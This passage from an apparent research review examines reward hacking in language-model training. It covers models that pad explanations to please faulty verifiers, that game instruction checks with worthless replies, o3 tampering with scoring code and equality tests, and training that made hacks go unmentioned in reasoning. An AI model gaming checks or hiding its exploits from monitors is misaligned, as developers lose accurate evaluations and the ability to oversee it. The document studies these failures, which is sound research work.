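The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, for 150 steps against each verifier. They also scored every answer with the exact reward, but used that score for training only in the control runs. Before this training, the model's true reward on 96 test cases was 0.731. The selection errors below come from a second check, which used the kinds of rules that appeared in training. Paired numbers come from two runs.

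| Verifier used for training | Selection error | True reward afterwards | Steps without a learning signal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 | 11, 24 |
| Language model identifies citations | 0.090 | 0.865 | 26 |
| One rule missing | 0.066 | 0.875, 0.840 | 16, 4 |
| Similar features confused | 0.036 | 0.844, 0.806 | 9, 12 |
| 5% of features misread | 0.080 | 0.821 | 0 |
| 15% of features misread | 0.192 | 0.678, 0.648 | 0 |
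| 30% of features misread | 0.351 | 0.641 | 0 |
| Outcome only | 0.453 | 0.714 | 137 |
| Recall only | 0.193 | 0.692 | 75 |
| Sufficiency | 0.209 | 0.667, 0.639 | 68, 51 |

In one sufficiency run, the verifier's score on the test cases reached 0.940 while the true reward fell to 0.667. Training on the exact reward had produced an average of 0.871. The model learned to pad its explanations with irrelevant features, citing 7.5 on average near the end of training, up from 6.0 at the start. The explanations had slightly fewer words, so a length check would have missed the exploit. The recall-only verifier led to the same behaviour.

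The outcome-only run failed for another reason. Training compared rewards within groups of eight answers to the same prompt. Almost every answer stated the right decision, so all eight usually got the same score and the model learned nothing from them. This happened in 137 of 150 training steps. A step reward fitted to the same verdicts could not have supplied the missing information, because a reward learner cannot distinguish good steps from bad ones when the returns are identical.

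The language model that identified citations scored explanations too generously at first, and Arunkumar and colleagues informally expected the policy to exploit it. However, its selection error was low, and it did no measurable harm in the one run that used it.

#### How far the result carries

In the first set of runs, a simple formula described the loss of true reward compared with exact training:

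loss ≈ β × selection error × share of steps with a learning signal.

The factor β was 1.81 for verifiers that scored explanations too high on average and 0.77 for those that scored them too low. For the first sufficiency run, the formula gives 1.81 × 0.209 × 0.547, or 0.21, and the actual loss was 0.204. Arunkumar and colleagues suggest that β is higher for lenient verifiers because they reward a bad habit that the policy can reach, while strict ones mostly waste good examples.

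The losses were smaller in a second implementation, which also included another model, Phi-3.5-mini. Training against the sufficiency verifier reduced the true reward in all ten runs, but only by 0.017 to 0.096, and three of the ten losses were within two standard errors of zero. Changes to numerical precision and the number of trained parameters did not explain the difference between implementations. With a better starting point, Phi's loss rose from 0.017 to 0.087, and its exact-reward control ended at 0.764 instead of 0.672. This suggests that a policy needs some competence before it can exploit this verifier.

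The researchers also tried the padded style on rules from real public software. The exploiting model cited nearly every relevant feature and had the highest combined score of six models, 0.779, although the differences were within the margin of error. Citing too much drew little penalty on these real decisions, so the habit did not show even with the correct formula.

The experiment covers one kind of task and models of about 4 billion parameters. A program, not people, determined which features each explanation cited, and the researchers designed the faults themselves. Each verifier gave a single score to a whole explanation, and none learned its scores from episode returns. The experiment therefore measures the damage a faulty outcome measure can do before any step reward adds to it.

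### Following the format without answering

Benchmarks such as IFBench, which automatically check instruction following, have an unintended fault. They add a checkable constraint to an ordinary request, but the program that checks the answer tests only the constraint. In an example from *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026), DeepSeek V4 Pro had to include exactly five numbers in its answer. It replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4" and passed. Language-model judges gave this reply 2 out of 10 for quality, compared with 9.33 for the model's answer to the same request without the constraint.

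Yoon and colleagues then used such checks as a training reward for models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Across five set-ups, the average rate of satisfied constraints rose from 27% to 45%, while response quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96. On prompts where the model failed the check before training and passed it afterwards, quality fell by 2.05 points, so the model evidently passed many of these checks by giving worse answers.

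Publicly released models show the same pattern. In all three pairs of OLMo 3 checkpoints that Yoon and colleagues compared, the version after reinforcement learning satisfied more constraints but gave worse answers. That training also included other tasks, so the comparison can't show that the constraint checks caused the decline, though the five controlled set-ups make this more plausible.

Their remedy, CALIF, measures how likely the original model would have been to write the response given only the request. Rewarding high likelihood without limit led to repeated phrases, so CALIF sets two bounds from the original model's answers with and without the constraint. A response between the bounds gets a bonus of 0.1 if it satisfies at least one constraint, a less likely response gets only the ordinary reward, and a more likely one gets no reward. With these bounds, constraint satisfaction reached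 35% and quality was 4.59, so CALIF kept less than half of the apparent gain from ordinary training. A language model rated quality, and it could also miss some flaws.

### Exploits in frontier models

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes exploits in much larger systems. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, asked OpenAI's reasoning model o3 to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The model's program found the correct answer in the running scoring code, which had already calculated it, and returned that answer. It also disabled a function that the scoring code needed to measure the program's running time. In another case, o3 changed the equality test so that any comparison with the correct answer came out as equal. Wang and colleagues classify this kind of tampering as environment-level exploitation, because the model changes the tests,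 tools or records through which developers observe it.

METR found such exploits in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a large collection of tasks. They were more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, which implies a rate of about 30%. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually used an exploit in every run. The model could see the whole scoring function in RE-Bench, which may have made exploits easier to find, but the rate may also have been higher because the tasks were harder.

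Misunderstanding of what users wanted does not seem to explain o3's behavior. When shown one of its own plans to exploit the scorer, o3 answered in all ten trials that the plan did not match the user's intention. Instructions had little effect on one task that METR ran 20 times per prompt. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a 2026 overview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that o3 exploited the scorer in 80% of runs with the original prompt and 95% when the prompt asked for methods that the designer intended. The difference is three runs, so it doesn't show that the instruction increased exploitation.

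These figures are probably incomplete, because when METR compared two ways of finding exploits on another model's runs, each missed cases that the other caught. METR also notes that o3 received no reward for its scores on these tests. The behaviour is evidence that o3 learned to exploit scorers during earlier training, but METR could not observe that training. METR does not say how developers assigned credit to individual steps, so it is unclear whether a learned step reward played a part.

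### Reports from inside developers

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied exploits in coding environments from the company's own production training. They first trained a model on artificial documents that described reward hacks, then applied reinforcement learning. Misaligned behaviour increased on all six of the study's evaluations around when successful hacks exceeded 2% of episodes. The baseline run used the same environments but discouraged hacking. Because the documents helped the model find the exploits, the experiment does not measure how often ordinary training would discover them. It is mainly evidence about what happens after a faulty outcome measure has rewarded a hack. Anthropic does not disclose whether training used a step reward learned from outcomes.

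MIRI describes a production case in which a reward error spread through later training data. An OpenAI reward model scored outputs that mentioned goblins and other mischievous creatures above similar outputs that didn't. Models trained on this reward learned to mention such creatures. OpenAI then fine-tuned new models on some of their outputs, and several generations of models mentioned creatures excessively. As in the corridor, the policy's behaviour influenced what later training rewarded or reinforced. But the reward model scored whole outputs, and MIRI does not say that the reward model learned from task outcomes.

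### Training pressure on written reasoning

METR warned in 2025 that penalising detected exploits could teach models to exploit scorers in less obvious ways. It suggested using a detector to find faults in the scorer and then fixing them. Google later reported evidence for METR's concern from a run in which training put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that features typical of reward hacking became 26% more common in the model's solutions during training, while words about hacking became 61% less common in its reasoning. The share of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

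The 61% drop is in vocabulary, and openly discussed hacks may have declined much less. If hacks increased in proportion to the typical features, 100 hacks at the start would have become 126 at the end. Silent hacks would then have risen from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. This estimate is rough because the features indicate hacking only indirectly.

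Google analysed a small existing run that was not part of any production model. After Google hid the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run. This supports the view that the pressure on the reasoning caused the decline, although the two runs may differ in other ways. Google does not disclose whether either run used a step reward learned from outcomes.

Such a reward could create similar pressure even if training did not act on the reasoning directly. Suppose reviewers catch 80% of the hacks that a model announces and 20% of the silent ones, and mark those episodes as failures. If failures score 0 and other episodes score 1, averaging the recorded returns gives announced hacks a reward of 0.2 and silent hacks a reward of 0.8. The step reward would then mainly discourage the model from mentioning its hacks, although the reviewers meant to discourage hacking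 itself.

### Realism and control

| Evidence | How the researchers identified failures | Comparison | Step reward learned from outcomes? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arunkumar and colleagues | Exact calculation | Training on the exact reward | No |
| Wu and Tang | Visible changes to the tests | Training without access to the tests | No |
| Yoon and colleagues | Ratings by language models | The same models before training, and CALIF | No |
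| METR | Detection methods and manual review | None for the training | Not disclosed |
| Anthropic's 2025 study | Successful hacks and six evaluations | A run that discouraged hacking | Not disclosed |
| Google's 2026 report | Features typical of hacking | A run after the reasoning was no longer visible | Not disclosed |

In the controlled studies, researchers could trace the damage to a particular fault, but they used small models and, in two cases, created the opportunity to exploit the measure themselves. METR found exploits that nobody had planted, in much more capable models. Its findings show that such behaviour survived the developers' training, but outsiders cannot repeat that training with one component changed to find the cause. The Anthropic and Google reports fall in between because each includes a comparison run but leaves out important details of the training.

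None of these studies trained one policy directly on a faulty outcome and another on step rewards fitted to that outcome. Step rewards could either speed up or delay learning of an exploit. In the software example, step rewards would be high for overwriting the tests after a few false successes, so the policy could adopt the exploit faster than it would with a single reward at the end. If the exploit were rare, a reward learner might instead average its value with that of similar legitimate steps, which would delay the policy in learning it. A fair test would give both policies the same number of false successes at the start, because early chance differences could determine which one finds the exploit first.
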